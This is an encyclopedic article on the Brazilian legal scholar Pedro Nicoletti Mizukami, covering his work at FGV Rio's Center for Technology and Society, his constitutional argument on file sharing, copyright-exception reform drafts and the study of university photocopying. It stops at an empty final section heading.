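# Pedro Nicoletti Mizukami: career and research on copyright in Brazil

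## Legal training, work at CTS and collaborators

Pedro Nicoletti Mizukami is a Brazilian legal scholar who writes about copyright, especially how people get books, music, films and software when the law or the price limits access. He took a master's degree in constitutional law in São Paulo and then worked as a researcher at the Center for Technology and Society (CTS) in Rio de Janeiro, where publications list him from 2008 to 2018. His subjects include file sharing, media piracy, Brazilian university students' use of photocopied readings, and a music scene in the northern city of Belém whose performers earn money without enforcing copyright. He wrote his main works with colleagues, apart from his master's dissertation.

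CTS is a research centre at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private university and research foundation. The lawyer Ronaldo Lemos founded the centre in 2003, a year after helping to found the law school. He directed it until 2013, when Nelson Jobim, a former judge of Brazil's Supreme Court, succeeded him. These dates come from Cliffipedia's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and a weak source for an institution's history, but other documents are consistent with them. Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing creative work, dates its agreement with Brazil to 2003 and lists CTS as its affiliated institution there. Luca Belli, a professor of digital governance, now directs the centre, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Luca Belli*.

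### The law he writes about

Brazilian copyright rests mainly on Law 9.610 of 1998. The guide *O que você precisa saber sobre licenças CC* explains that the law defines what counts as a work and who counts as its author, sets the conditions for protection, and lists the author's rights and their limits. A work must be original, and its author must have given it some outward form. Ideas themselves remain free for anyone to use.

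Mizukami is interested in copyright's exceptions and limitations, the rules that let people use a work without the rightsholder's permission. He and his co-authors use the two terms interchangeably. Lea Shaver explains the international background in her introduction to *Access to Knowledge in Brazil* (2010), an essay collection she edited. The Berne Convention and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, require member countries to protect a work for the author's lifetime and at least fifty years more. They also let national legislatures define when people may copy, share or modify a work without permission. Brazil is therefore largely free to choose its own exceptions, and its 1998 statute narrowed an earlier one for private copying, a year before Napster brought file sharing to a mass public.

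Mizukami's first argument against that choice came from constitutional law. Article 5 of Brazil's 1988 Constitution protects property, but its clause XXIII also requires property to fulfil a "social function", meaning it must serve social ends as well as its owner. In the familiar case of land, the federal government may expropriate a rural estate for land reform, with compensation, if the owner fails to put it to adequate use. In his master's dissertation, *Função social da propriedade intelectual* (2007), Mizukami examined whether a similar duty binds copyright owners and what it would then permit the public to do.

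His later work is part of access to knowledge, a movement and policy approach that judges intellectual property rules by how widely they let people use and produce knowledge. Shaver traces it to the campaigns of the late 1990s for cheaper HIV medicines. Farmers worried about rights over seeds, teachers short of learning materials and programmers opposed to software patents also joined. "Knowledge" here includes data, tools, inventions, art and popular media as well as scholarship, and "access" includes the chance to make and alter such things as well as read them. In 2004 Brazil and Argentina proposed that the World Intellectual Property Organization adopt a development agenda. The organisation's general assembly approved 45 recommendations in 2007, one of which names access to knowledge as a goal.

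### From São Paulo to CTS

The Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) dates the dissertation to 29 June 2007 and names Maria Garcia as its supervisor. The 551-page work concludes that the Constitution leaves room for lawful file sharing. The biographical notes in his 2008, 2018 and 2021 publications do not mention a first degree, so where and when he began his legal studies is unknown.

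By the following year he was working with CTS. The Information Society Project, a research centre at Yale Law School, had begun a series of books on access to knowledge in countries of the global South, funded by the MacArthur Foundation. The first volume, on Brazil, came out in 2008, and Bloomsbury Academic reissued it in 2010 as the edition that Shaver edited. A note to one chapter describes Mizukami as "Master of Laws and CTS Researcher". The reissue cites works from 2009 and 2010, so Shaver must have revised at least her own introduction, and the note could date from either edition. There is little doubt, however, that he was involved in 2008, and he had a fairly central role in this international project about a year after his master's degree. He is the first-named author of two of the book's four research chapters, one on businesses built around freely copied content and one on copyright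 exceptions. Shaver also thanks him and Mônica Guise as her primary contacts at FGV's law schools in Rio and São Paulo, and says they answered every call for "one more round" of edits.

Mizukami is listed as CTS project staff in Instituto Overmundo's August 2010 report, *Media Piracy and Enforcement in Brazil*. Overmundo was a separate Rio organisation with close ties to CTS, because Lemos directed CTS while sitting on Overmundo's board.

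An undated Creative Commons page on the Brazilian affiliate lists Mizukami in the CTS team with Luiz Moncau, Eduardo Magrani and Mariana Giorgetti Valente. It lists Lemos first in a second team at ITS Rio, a separate institute of technology and society, which suggests a date after he gave up the directorship of CTS in 2013. Valente's career note in *Da fotocopiadora à nuvem* (2021), a collection on access to educational materials by Reia, Francisco and colleagues that Mizukami helped to organise, places her at the Rio law school in 2013 and 2014. The page therefore probably describes those two years. If so, Mizukami stayed at CTS after Lemos, its founder, left.

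He also held a coordinating role there, though his own notes do not list it as a title. In the introduction to the 2021 collection, Jhessica Reia writes that the two of them coordinated the Brazilian part of an international study of how university students get their course materials. Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work, which took place mainly between 2013 and 2018. Joe Karaganis, then vice president of the American Assembly at Columbia University, coordinated the whole study across countries including India, South Africa, Argentina and Poland. Reia's account is good evidence because she shared the job, but it concerns one project and does not show that he headed the centre or a department.

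The evidence that Mizukami taught is weaker. On 13 October 2015 he was a witness at a public hearing held by a committee of inquiry into cybercrime in the lower house of Brazil's Congress. The hearing record, the Câmara dos Deputados' *CPI* (2015), describes him as "Professor" at CTS. No other dated source gives him a teaching title. Congressional staff may have used the word as a courtesy, or he may have taught courses at the law school that his later notes omit. Some colleagues' notes are more detailed. Reia's, for example, lists work as a professor and project leader at CTS from 2011 to 2019.

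The hearing took place the year after Brazil passed the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out rights and duties for internet users and companies. No dated source gives Mizukami a named role in the law, though his employer and interests would make one plausible. The closest link is in a dissertation on internet regulation, where Brito Cruz (2019) thanks him for inspiration and conversation in a list that also includes Lemos, Moncau, Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza and Joana Varon. The acknowledgement connects him with people who were discussing such questions, but it is not evidence that he drafted any part of the law.

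The contributor notes to Karaganis (2018), *Shadow Libraries*, the book that came out of the study of course materials, give the fullest description of Mizukami's position. They describe him as a researcher at CTS with a master's degree in constitutional law from PUC-SP, and as a PhD candidate in public policy at the Institute of Economics of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They list his interests as access to knowledge, piracy, open licensing and internet regulation. The doctorate took him outside law faculties, although in his 2007 dissertation he had already treated copyright exceptions as a matter of public policy as much as of legal doctrine.

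It is unclear whether he finished his doctorate. His entry in the 2021 collection is the shortest in the book, two lines in Portuguese that list him as research director of an organisation called CNTR and repeat the master's degree. It mentions neither a doctorate nor CTS. Reia and colleagues do not explain what CNTR stands for, and the acronym alone is not enough to identify the organisation. This is his last dated affiliation on record, and his post may have changed since.

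CTS has taken up newer subjects. In 2025, FGV Direito Rio called for papers on artificial intelligence, data protection, cybersecurity and digital platforms. Mizukami has no known publication or public statement on AI.

### Collaborators

Lemos was the senior partner in the early work. He held a doctorate in law, taught at the law school and ran the centre when he and Mizukami wrote the chapter on open business, which means earning money from goods and services sold around freely copied content. The chapter's main case was tecnobrega, the music scene in Belém, and the two men thank Oona Castro for "invaluable help" with the case study. Bruno Magrani and Souza joined them for the companion chapter on copyright exceptions. Souza was for a time deputy coordinator of CTS. Bruno Magrani and Eduardo Magrani, of the Creative Commons team, are different people.

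In 2010 Castro was executive director of Instituto Overmundo and one of its two staff members on the piracy report, with Olívia Bandeira. The CTS staff on the report were Mizukami and Luiz Fernando Moncau, who later became the centre's public lead for Creative Commons in Brazil. Piracy also connected Mizukami's work with that of Karaganis, who edited the international volume *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* in 2011. Karaganis writes in his introduction to *Shadow Libraries* that the book grew out of the earlier volume. His team had expected the widespread copying of music and film to extend to academic books, but found in 2009 and 2010 that it had not yet done so. The research on students followed up on this finding.

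From 2013 on, Mizukami's most frequent co-author was Jhessica (Jess) Reia, who had a first degree in public policy from the University of São Paulo and went on to a master's and a doctorate in communication at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They wrote the Brazilian report in the Open Society Foundations' *Mapping Digital Media* series with Joana Varon, published in 2013. Reia and Mizukami then wrote the Brazilian chapter of *Shadow Libraries*, on photocopying and online sharing at universities. Karaganis credits both with the research as well as the writing.

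They organised the 2021 collection with two more people from CTS. Pedro Augusto Pereira Francisco, a law graduate turned anthropologist, had been a project leader and researcher there from 2009 to 2018. Bruna Castanheira de Freitas, a lawyer, was studying for a doctorate at the Institute of Economics where Mizukami had enrolled. Reia and colleagues also had outside help, including from the statistician Kaizô Beltrão, who advised on the student survey.

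Mizukami's research methods changed with his collaborators. Lemos, Magrani and Souza were colleagues at a law school, and the chapter they wrote with him on copyright exceptions relies mainly on the statute and legal scholarship about it, along with two case studies. The group around Reia, who had training in communication, anthropology and public policy, interviewed people in publishing and education, ran focus groups and surveyed students in Rio.

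## The 2007 dissertation on file sharing and the Constitution

In his master's dissertation, Mizukami asked how Brazil's 1988 Constitution applies to file sharing on the internet. Lawyers at the time generally regarded the unauthorised exchange of copyrighted music, films and books as infringement. Mizukami thought Brazilian legal writers had rarely discussed the constitutional side of copyright and had covered it inadequately, especially on new problems such as file sharing.

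Mizukami hypothesized that the Constitution's social function clause (article 5, XXIII) could be used to determine which kinds of copying copyright owners have to tolerate. If the duty in that clause also binds copyright owners, lawyers can answer the question by working out what it requires of them.

The hypothesis depends on two assumptions. One is that copyright counts as property under the Constitution. Costa and Ferreira accept this in *A função social nos direitos autorais*. They also adopt a strong version of the owner's duty to fulfil a social function from the civil lawyers Gustavo Tepedino and Anderson Schreiber, who hold that the Constitution protects only property that fulfils its social function. On this view, the duty is part of the right from the start, so a court that enforces it takes nothing from the owner.

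The other assumption, that the duty is definite enough to decide cases, is harder to defend. The Constitution lists what owners of rural land must do, including respecting labour law, but has no such list for copyright. Fairbanks and Souza, in *Precedentes Judiciais e o Paradigma das Limitações aos Direitos Autorais*, see the vagueness as deliberate, because it lets judges adapt the clause to new facts. They add that the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure treats a judgment as unreasoned if it invokes an indeterminate concept without explaining why the concept applies to the case. That rule requires judges to give reasons but does not specify which reasons are good.

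### Law, norms, markets and architecture

Mizukami framed the problem with a theory from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied to the judge Frank Easterbrook, who doubted that the law of cyberspace deserved study as a separate subject. Lessig argued that lawyers can learn something general from the internet about the limits of law as a regulator. In his theory, four forces constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical world or a computer system is built.

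All four affect file sharing. Under the statute, a person who copies an album can be sued for damages. Friends may regard the copying as normal, or even generous. The price of the album affects how tempting a free copy is, and the software determines whether copying takes one click or is nearly impossible. A legislature that only raises the penalty may therefore achieve little. These forces can also favour the copyright owner, since a technical lock can block a use that the statute permits.

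This is why the dissertation discusses public policy at length, especially which policies would produce the best set of copyright exceptions. Lessig's theory helps with that discussion by predicting the likely effects of a change in the law, but Mizukami also needed a theory of interpretation to determine what the Brazilian Constitution permits.

### Müller and Alexy

He used two such theories, under a general view of legal science taken from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. Kelsen held that a legal text usually allows several readings within limits, and that legal scholars can identify those readings, but choosing one is a policy decision. This may be why the dissertation's main conclusion is about what the Constitution leaves room for.

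The German jurist Friedrich Müller separates the text of a legal provision from the norm that decides a case. A judge first interprets the text to find out what it is meant to regulate, then studies the part of social life it concerns. The judge uses both to build a general norm, then derives from it a decision for the parties. The same words can therefore produce different norms for a cattle ranch and a music file, because the two differ in ways that matter to the provision. Eros Grau, then a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, expressed a similar view in a 2010 opinion quoted by Fairbanks and Souza, writing that the interpreter produces the norm from texts and from reality.

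Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, starts from a distinction between rules and principles, which Dias and Vaz e Dias (2025) explain in *O tratamento das paródias e paráfrases como exceção aos direitos autorais*. A valid rule applies completely or not at all, and if two rules conflict, one has to give way, for example because it is older or more general. When two principles conflict, both remain valid, and the judge asks which weighs more in the circumstances. For Alexy, most constitutional rights are principles, which the state must realise as far as the facts and the other principles allow. He tests a restriction on a right by asking whether it serves its purpose, whether a milder measure would serve it equally well, and whether the gain justifies the loss.

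For a ban on file sharing, the test would begin with whether the ban protects authors' incomes. It would then compare the ban with a milder measure, such as a levy on internet connections that paid authors without restricting users. Finally, it would weigh any remaining benefit to authors against the public's loss of access to culture and education.

Mizukami was right to apply Müller's and Alexy's theories separately. Müller distrusted balancing rights against each other because he thought it gave judges too little guidance and too much freedom. An argument that used Müller's method for one step and Alexy's for the next would contradict itself. Keeping the theories separate also lets a reader reject balancing without rejecting the whole dissertation.

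### How strong the conclusions are

Mizukami's most cautious conclusion is that the Constitution leaves room for file sharing and for related conduct that lawyers then treated as infringement. He did not conclude that this is the only correct interpretation, or that Brazilians who shared files in 2007 were already safe from lawsuits.

Mizukami concluded more firmly that maximalist copyright goes beyond any reasonable interpretation of the Constitution. This policy makes owners' control as broad as possible and exceptions as few as possible.

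Mizukami concludes that the exceptions in Law 9.610/98 are too narrow to satisfy the social function of intellectual property, and that they are unconstitutional if courts read them restrictively. A court that accepts this can either strike the provisions down or read them broadly and leave them in force.

The dissertation's conclusion about the statute does not establish its conclusion about file sharing. A court could decide that the exceptions must extend beyond their literal wording to cover students and libraries, and still hold that sharing a new film with strangers is infringement.

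### A student and an out-of-print book

Suppose a student needs a book that has been out of print for fifteen years. The publisher has no plans to reissue it, second-hand copies are unavailable, and the university library has one copy. The student scans the whole book for private study.

Article 46 of Law 9.610/98 lets a person make a single copy of short excerpts for private use, without seeking profit. On a restrictive reading, the student may scan a few pages but not the whole book. Nobody sells the book any more, but the statute has no exception for out-of-print works. Bruno Hammes, whom Morato quotes in *Limitações aos Direitos Autorais*, defends this reading on the grounds that exceptions depart from the general rule and so permit only the acts they expressly list. The student would need the copyright owner's permission, and after fifteen years the owner may be hard to identify.

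If Mizukami is right, this restrictive reading is unconstitutional. A judge following Müller would look at how academic books go out of print and how students get their readings, and could build a norm requiring an owner who has stopped supplying a book to tolerate a private copy. Under Alexy's method, the judge would weigh the owner's control against the student's education. Allan Rocha de Souza (Fairbanks's co-author, not Mizukami's CTS colleague Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza) argues in *Direito Autoral e educação* that the right to education and copyright have the same constitutional rank, so neither wins automatically. In this case the student has a great deal to lose, while the owner has little to lose beyond the chance of a future reissue.

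This is an easy case for the broad reading. A publisher considering a new edition has more reason to object if the student uploads the scan for thousands of strangers. If the file is a film still showing in cinemas, nobody can argue that the owner has abandoned the market, so the case for copying has to depend on access to culture more generally. The dissertation's claim about file sharing has to cover at least some of these harder cases.

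### The author's exclusive right

The most direct objection is that the copyright clause in the same article of the Constitution does not mention a social function. Article 5, XXVII gives authors the exclusive right to use, publish and reproduce their works, and lets them pass it on to their heirs for a period set by law. The clause on inventions and trademarks, XXIX, does refer to the interest of society, so an opponent can argue that the drafters deliberately left such a condition out of the copyright clause.

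Copyright resembles property only in part. Dias and Vaz e Dias distinguish an author's moral rights, such as the right to be named, from the economic rights to reproduce and sell the work. The student with the scanner leaves the author's name in place and interferes only with the economic rights, which do resemble property. This distinction answers the objection that a duty designed for landowners looks out of place among personal rights. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for interpreting federal statutes, places copyright among the most personal rights, beside privacy, liberty and life, according to *Direito Autoral* (2025), a bulletin summarising the court's decisions.

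Alexy's distinction creates a further difficulty for Mizukami. Dias and Vaz e Dias describe the constitutional clauses on copyright as minimum rules of protection. If XXVII is a rule in Alexy's sense, a judge must apply it in full, without weighing it against anything else. But Law 9.610/98 would then violate the Constitution by letting anyone write a parody or a paraphrase without permission, within limits, and hardly anyone thinks it does. Dias and Vaz e Dias themselves balance copyright against freedom of expression. Once some exceptions are legitimate, the exclusive right cannot be absolute, and the disagreement is about who may create exceptions.

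The opposing view is most persuasive on this point. Congress weighed these interests in 1998 and wrote a list of exceptions to copyright. Judges who add to it under a clause as vague as the social function are arguably doing the legislature's work, and authors and publishers cannot know in advance what they own. Mizukami's argument overcomes this objection only if the listed exceptions allow less than the Constitution requires. That is plausible for the out-of-print book, where the restrictive reading harms the student and gives the owner almost nothing, but much less obvious for file sharing as a whole.

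Other writers who balanced the same rights disagreed about the result. *A utilização das obras intelectuais autorais frente às novas tecnologias* (2010) places non-profit uses within the social function of copyright because they serve information, culture and education. Waldofsky, in a 2013 student monograph, also weighs access to culture against property, but treats unauthorised sharing and downloading as unlawful in principle and blames their spread on gaps in legislation and case law. The result of balancing depends a lot on who does it, which is roughly what Müller feared.

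### The courts and the list of exceptions

On 15 March 2011 the STJ decided a case that has guided the debate since. The Catholic archdiocese of Vitória had played music at a nonprofit religious event in a school. ECAD, the central office that collects fees for public performances of music, demanded payment. The state court of Espírito Santo sided with ECAD and held that the exceptions cover only what the statute expressly states. An STJ panel unanimously reversed the decision.

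According to Fairbanks and Souza, Justice Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the article on performance fees defines only the *prima facie* extent of the owner's right, and that a court determines the real extent after taking the limits into account. In his view, the exceptions in articles 46 to 48 show how the legislature balanced copyright against values such as culture, science, privacy and worship in particular situations, but those values must matter in other situations too. He concluded that the list of exceptions is illustrative and that courts must apply it in the light of fundamental rights.

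The ruling's vocabulary is close to Alexy's, and its result is close to what Mizukami had argued for four years earlier. The court kept the statute in force by reading it broadly, one of the two options his conditional conclusion leaves open. However, there is no sign that the dissertation influenced the ruling. Fairbanks and Souza identify the work of Leonardo Macedo Poli and Souza himself as the scholarship behind it. Souza also supervised Costa and Ferreira's article, so these writers' agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than the number of publications suggests.

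The STJ also applies the three-step test from the Berne Convention and TRIPS, so a socially useful copy can still be unlawful after the ruling. An unauthorised use must be a special case, must not conflict with the normal commercial exploitation of the work, and must not unjustifiably harm the author's legitimate interests. In its August 2025 bulletin, the STJ states that a reproduction must meet all three conditions and lists decisions from the 2011 case to one published in June 2025.

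The boundary is contested in cases about music at events. In the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 1.575.225* (2016), the Second Section, which brings together the court's two private-law panels, held by five votes to four that a school owed no fees for its June festival, a traditional winter celebration with folk music. The festival was part of the school's teaching and made no profit. Sanseverino cast the deciding vote. Yet the August 2025 bulletin also records as settled, in ECAD's favour, that organisers of public events owe fees whether or not they seek a profit, as do hosts of private parties in rented halls. A second bulletin, the STJ's *Direito Autoral V* (October 2025), adds that judges should normally grant an injunction when someone threatens to infringe copyright.

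Scholars still describe the law differently. In a summary of recent developments, Souza and Luca Schirru write that courts now treat the exceptions as flexible and not limited to those in the statute. Dias and Vaz e Dias take the 2011 decision as the reference point for later case law, but still write that the exceptions should be interpreted restrictively. The 2011 ruling also has limited formal force. The 2015 code requires courts to keep their case law stable and coherent, but it does not list ordinary rulings by a single panel among the decisions that judges must follow.

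Neither the 2011 case nor the 2016 case involved file sharing, but the three-step test would probably treat the two examples above differently. Dias and Vaz e Dias cite the jurist Maristela Basso for the view that the test exists to stop free copies from competing with copies the owner has put on the market. A private scan of a book that nobody sells hardly competes with anything, so the student has a reasonable argument under the current case law. Sharing a film during its cinema run offers the public a free substitute for a ticket, so it would probably fail the test's second condition.

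## Copyright exceptions, photocopying and law reform

A year after his dissertation, which dealt with the Constitution, Mizukami wrote a chapter on the copyright statute, Law 9.610/98, with Lemos, Bruno Magrani and Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza. "Exceptions and Limitations to Copyright in Brazil: A Call for Reform", published in Shaver's collection, argues that the law has so few exceptions that ordinary Brazilians break it all the time, and that Congress should add more. Mizukami compared drafts of a reform bill in 2012, and in 2018 he and Reia wrote a study of how students get their readings.

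### Copyright's origin in criminal law

Mizukami and his three co-authors begin their history of Brazilian copyright with the Imperial Criminal Code of 1830. Other histories usually begin with an 1827 statute on higher education, which gave professors a ten-year privilege over their lecture notes, but the four consider that privilege too narrow to count. The 1830 code punished anyone who reproduced a Brazilian citizen's writings or drawings without permission. The offender paid a fine and lost the copies to the author. Protection lasted for the author's life, plus ten years if there were heirs. Brazil had no civil statute on copyright until 1898, so for almost seventy years the criminal law defined both the right and its duration.

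The Penal Code still makes any infringement a crime. Someone who infringes without seeking a profit risks three months to a year in prison, or a fine. Such penalties are controversial in Europe and North America, but the authors write that Brazilian lawyers take them for granted.

They also complain that Brazilian law has never stated what copyright is for. The 1891 Constitution probably took the idea of a copyright clause from the United States, but it left out the American clause's purpose, the progress of science and useful arts. The 1898 statute listed seven exceptions without giving reasons for them, and later statutes did the same. This made it easier for Congress to cut an exception without asking whom it served.

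For private copying, the Civil Code of 1916 allowed a person to copy a whole work for non-commercial use, but only by hand, so using a typewriter was an infringement. The 2008 account of this rule cites the specific clause and is probably correct, although Mizukami and Reia wrote in 2018 that the code did not allow full copies. The 1973 statute allowed one full copy by any method, and the 1998 statute reduced this to "small excerpts".

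### The gaps and the scholars

The authors found no exception for libraries copying books to preserve them, teachers showing one scene of a film in class, or viewers recording programmes to watch later. The statute permits parody only if it does not discredit the original, which rules out much parody. It also lets students take notes at lectures, but the authors argue that the real effect of this supposed exception is to stop students from publishing their notes.

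They also thought that Congress had restored full private copying by accident. In 2003 it increased the penalties for piracy, apparently working from the text of the 1973 statute. They interpreted the amended Penal Code to mean that a person who makes a single full copy for private use, without profit, commits no crime. They concluded that such copies are legal again, because the later law prevails over the earlier one. This goes too far, because a criminal rule does not settle whether the copier owes the owner damages in civil court. Their interpretation also undermines their conclusion that Brazil is "a nation of criminals", since a student who copies one book for private study would not be a criminal.

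The chapter in Shaver criticizes legal scholars most harshly. Few Brazilians wrote about copyright, and most law schools taught it only as an elective, if at all. The specialists insisted that courts should read exceptions narrowly, for two reasons. One was article 4 of the statute, but the chapter points out that this article is about interpreting contracts. The other, which Hammes also gave, was that exceptions depart from the general rule. The chapter replies that copyright is itself an exception to the public's freedom to use culture. This reply defeats the second argument but does not prove that courts should read exceptions broadly, because the two sides disagree about which rule is the general one.

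The authors suggest that the specialists held this view because most of them also worked as lawyers for the content industry, but they offer little evidence for this. They quote one textbook writer, Plínio Cabral, who attacked photocopied course folders in the same terms as the publishers, but give no data on the specialists' clients. They also acknowledge in a footnote that Eduardo Vieira Manso had argued in 1980 for treating non-commercial uses as free, so not all specialists agreed. The authors had commitments too, since CTS promoted open licensing. Still, their description of the prevailing doctrine seems fair for 2008, three years before the STJ held that the statutory list is only illustrative.

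Much of the public already assumed that private, non-commercial copying was legal. In 2006 an industry association, ADEPI, ordered fans to stop distributing Portuguese subtitles for American television series. The fan site Lost Brasil complied, but other fans took over the work and added protests against ADEPI to the subtitles. Some thought the statute allowed this because it excludes "subtitles" from copyright protection, along with calendars and organisers, but the word cannot refer to film dialogue in that context.

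### Four drafts of a reform

Congress was already considering three bills on photocopying when the 2008 chapter came out. Senator Valdir Raupp proposed letting people copy up to 25 per cent of a work for private use. Representative Antonio Carlos Mendes Thame's bill would have let university students copy whole books. Representative Bilac Pinto proposed banning photocopiers from universities. A committee rejected the ban in June 2008 and proposed limiting Thame's exception to out-of-print books. None of the three bills became law.

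Under the musician Gilberto Gil and his successor, Juca Ferreira, the Ministry of Culture prepared a general reform of the copyright statute and opened a draft to public consultation in 2010. Mizukami's *Brazilian Copyright Reform Draft Bills* (2012) translates the exceptions in four successive drafts and sets them beside the existing law, with his notes. According to Infojustice, which published the table, staff from the Gil and Ferreira years wrote the last draft that the government officially released. Two later drafts came from the staff of the next minister, Ana de Hollanda, and leaked in 2011.

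The drafts changed the rule on private copying as follows:

| Version | What a person could copy | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Law 9.610/98 | Small excerpts | One copy, made by the user, without profit |
| Consultation draft, 2010 | A whole work | One copy, made by the user for personal, non-commercial use, from a legitimately acquired work |
| Post-consultation draft | A whole work | One copy, made by a natural person for private, non-commercial use; the work legally published and legitimately obtained, but not rented |
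| Both drafts leaked in 2011 | A whole work | No change from the post-consultation draft |

Mizukami thought all of these proposals were "far from ideal" but better than the law in force. He noticed that the later drafts excluded rented works but did not mention borrowed ones, although a separate clause on film clubs excluded both. A student could therefore argue that copying a whole library book would be legal. The Portuguese wording supports this argument, because the post-consultation draft replaced *adquirida* (acquired) with *obtida* (obtained). Mizukami's English wording does not show this change.

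As the table shows, most of the cuts to the exceptions were already in the post-consultation draft, written with advice from an interministerial group on intellectual property before De Hollanda took office. That draft removed a separate exception for out-of-print works and no longer let libraries show their collections over closed digital networks. It added a classroom exception for excerpts but prohibited publishing them in course readers. Supporters of the reform blamed De Hollanda, who had ties to the recording industry, for stopping it, but her staff kept nearly all of the draft's text.

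They did change the clause at the end of the list, which dealt with uses the drafters had not foreseen. The 2010 version permitted any use for education, information, research or creative work, as long as it met conditions taken from the three-step test. A teacher who thought a use met them could go ahead without asking or paying anyone. The post-consultation draft instead allowed judges to authorise uses similar to those on the list. The use had to have no commercial purpose and not compete with the work's normal exploitation, and the user had to name the author where possible.

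The first leaked draft replaced the duty to name the author with a ban on unjustified harm to the author's interests, including moral rights. The second removed the reference to moral rights. It also changed the judges' role from authorising a use to recognising that the use did not infringe copyright, which looks more like a defence for someone whom an owner has already sued.

The dispute is partly about who applies the test. The Berne Convention addresses it to legislatures, while the drafts would have had users or judges apply it to individual cases. On the wording, Mizukami pointed out that both leaked drafts protected the author's "interests", where the treaty protects only "legitimate interests". Without the word "legitimate", an owner could argue that any lost advantage counts. The drafts' ban on commercial purposes was also stricter than the treaty and could have excluded teaching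 at for-profit universities.

### The copy shop

Mizukami and Reia wrote "The Copy Shop and the Cloud" for Karaganis's *Shadow Libraries*. They drew on newspaper reports, congressional records and about twenty interviews with publishers, librarians, booksellers, officials and others. Between November 2014 and April 2015, a survey team collected 2,340 responses in person from medicine, communication and law students in the city of Rio, excluding first-years. The study also included a focus group in each field. Mizukami and Reia warn that the results describe Rio, not the whole country, and expect that students outside the big cities photocopy and download without permission more often.

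On most campuses, lecturers left folders of readings at a copy shop, where students asked for a folder and copied what they needed. Student unions, library staff or contractors ran the shops. The State University of Rio de Janeiro had about eleven in its main building.

Publishers founded the Brazilian Reprographic Rights Association (ABDR) in 1992 to sell universities licences for photocopying. Universities had little reason to buy them while the 1973 statute allowed full private copies. Late in the debate on the 1998 law, ABDR secured an amendment that limited private copying to small excerpts made "by the copyist". The justification for the amendment cited a billion copies of entire books a year. That figure cannot be right, because it would mean about 370 books for each of the roughly 2.7 million university students Brazil had in 2000.

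The new law made licences easier to sell. Copy shops paid R$100 a month plus R$10 per thousand copies, and could reproduce no more than 10 per cent of a work. ABDR had agreements with 126 institutions by March 1999 and about two thousand by 2004. (In 2008 Mizukami and his co-authors described this as "what little licensing" ABDR had authorised.) But some publishers thought ABDR was failing to enforce its agreements. In 1999 they formed a rival body, which carried out fifteen raids on universities in 2001 and at least thirty in 2002. In 2004 ABDR stopped granting licences and readmitted the breakaway publishers.

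Between late 2004 and October 2005, ABDR filed twenty lawsuits and initiated 150 police raids on copy shops and universities. Police confiscated lecturers' folders. PUC-SP offered to run an online system that would monitor copying and pay royalties, but ABDR refused. ABDR offered university libraries a 40 per cent discount on books if the universities policed copying themselves, but they refused. The University of São Paulo, PUC-SP and FGV then passed internal rules that allowed students to copy chapters, articles and whole books that had been out of print for at least ten years. Mizukami had ties to both PUC-SP and FGV, so he was not a neutral observer of this conflict.

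A decade later, students in Rio still relied heavily on copy shops. Mizukami and Reia asked them to name their main source of readings:

| Main source | Medicine | Communication | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopies | 38% | 44% | 17% | 33% |
| New books | 24% | 19% | 46% | 30% |
| Downloads | 24% | 29% | 25% | 26% |
| Used books | 4% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 3% | 4% | 6% |

Law students bought more books because legislation changes quickly and because they wanted a library for their working lives. Communication students mostly read excerpts from many books. Over 90 per cent of all students photocopied at least some of their readings. Despite the campaigns, 68 per cent did not know how much of a book they could legally copy.

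### The publishers' case

Publishers argued that copying was destroying their market. ABDR's lawyer, Dalton Morato, pointed out that the number of copies of university books fell from 30.6 million in 1995 to 16.9 million in 2004, while universities were expanding. He said publishing for universities would become economically impossible if the decline continued. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, an American industry group, put US publishers' losses in Brazil at $18 million for 2004. It complained that professors prepared photocopied readings before the first day of class, so booksellers never had a chance to sell the books. It also called the University of São Paulo's rules a "terrible precedent".

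Representative Rodrigo Rocha Loures, who had proposed narrowing Thame's bill in 2008, made another argument. In Shaver, Mizukami and his co-authors report Loures's view that if students cannot afford books and libraries do not stock enough of them, the state should solve the problem and not pass the cost to private companies. This is a good objection to a broad exception, but it is weaker for out-of-print books, where a publisher has little to lose. Loures accepted an exception for those.

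Mizukami and Reia reply in Karaganis that publishers could never realistically have turned most of this copying into sales. Their best evidence comes from ABDR's own Morato, who described the typical student as someone who works by day, studies at a private institution by night and can pay for nothing beyond tuition. Such a student would not buy the book if the copy shop closed. Prices also support their argument. A 2012 study by a consumer institute found that a medical student at the University of São Paulo would need about $3,405 to buy the first semester's materials, almost six times the average monthly income of a worker in the city.

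The survey results are more mixed than their reply suggests. 38 per cent of students said that if copying were impossible, they could buy at most two-fifths of their readings. The other 62 per cent said they could buy more, including 25 per cent who could afford nearly everything, so some photocopies probably replace sales. The survey cannot show how many, because students reported what they could afford, not what they would buy. Students were spending an average of $78 a semester on new books and $27 on photocopies.

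Mizukami and Reia propose broader exceptions for works that are hard to buy, and a fair collective licence that would pay publishers for copying beyond those exceptions. They note that the Brazilian state already funds much of the system through research grants, university salaries, textbook purchases and tax breaks, and argue that it should use this money to widen access.

### The partial move online

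Copying moved only partly online. In 2009 a copy shop at the University of São Paulo raised its price by half, to R$0.15 a page. The literature student Thiago Cândido and his classmates responded by sharing their readings on a blog, Livros de Humanas, which grew to 2,496 books and articles and more than ten thousand page views a day. ABDR sued and won at trial and on appeal, and the site closed. No comparable student-run collection had replaced it by 2017. The more general site Lê Livros offered about 7,500 titles, but few of the surveyed students seemed to use it.

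Most sharing was on a smaller scale, through email, Facebook groups and Dropbox folders for a single class. Sixty per cent of students photographed printed readings, and most of those shared the pictures. Publishers sold universities subscriptions to digital libraries, but Mauro Koogan, a founder of one such library, Minha Biblioteca, admitted that students used it very little. Brazil's large open-access and journal programmes did not help undergraduates much either, because their courses relied more on textbooks and chapters than on journal articles.

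### Where reform stands

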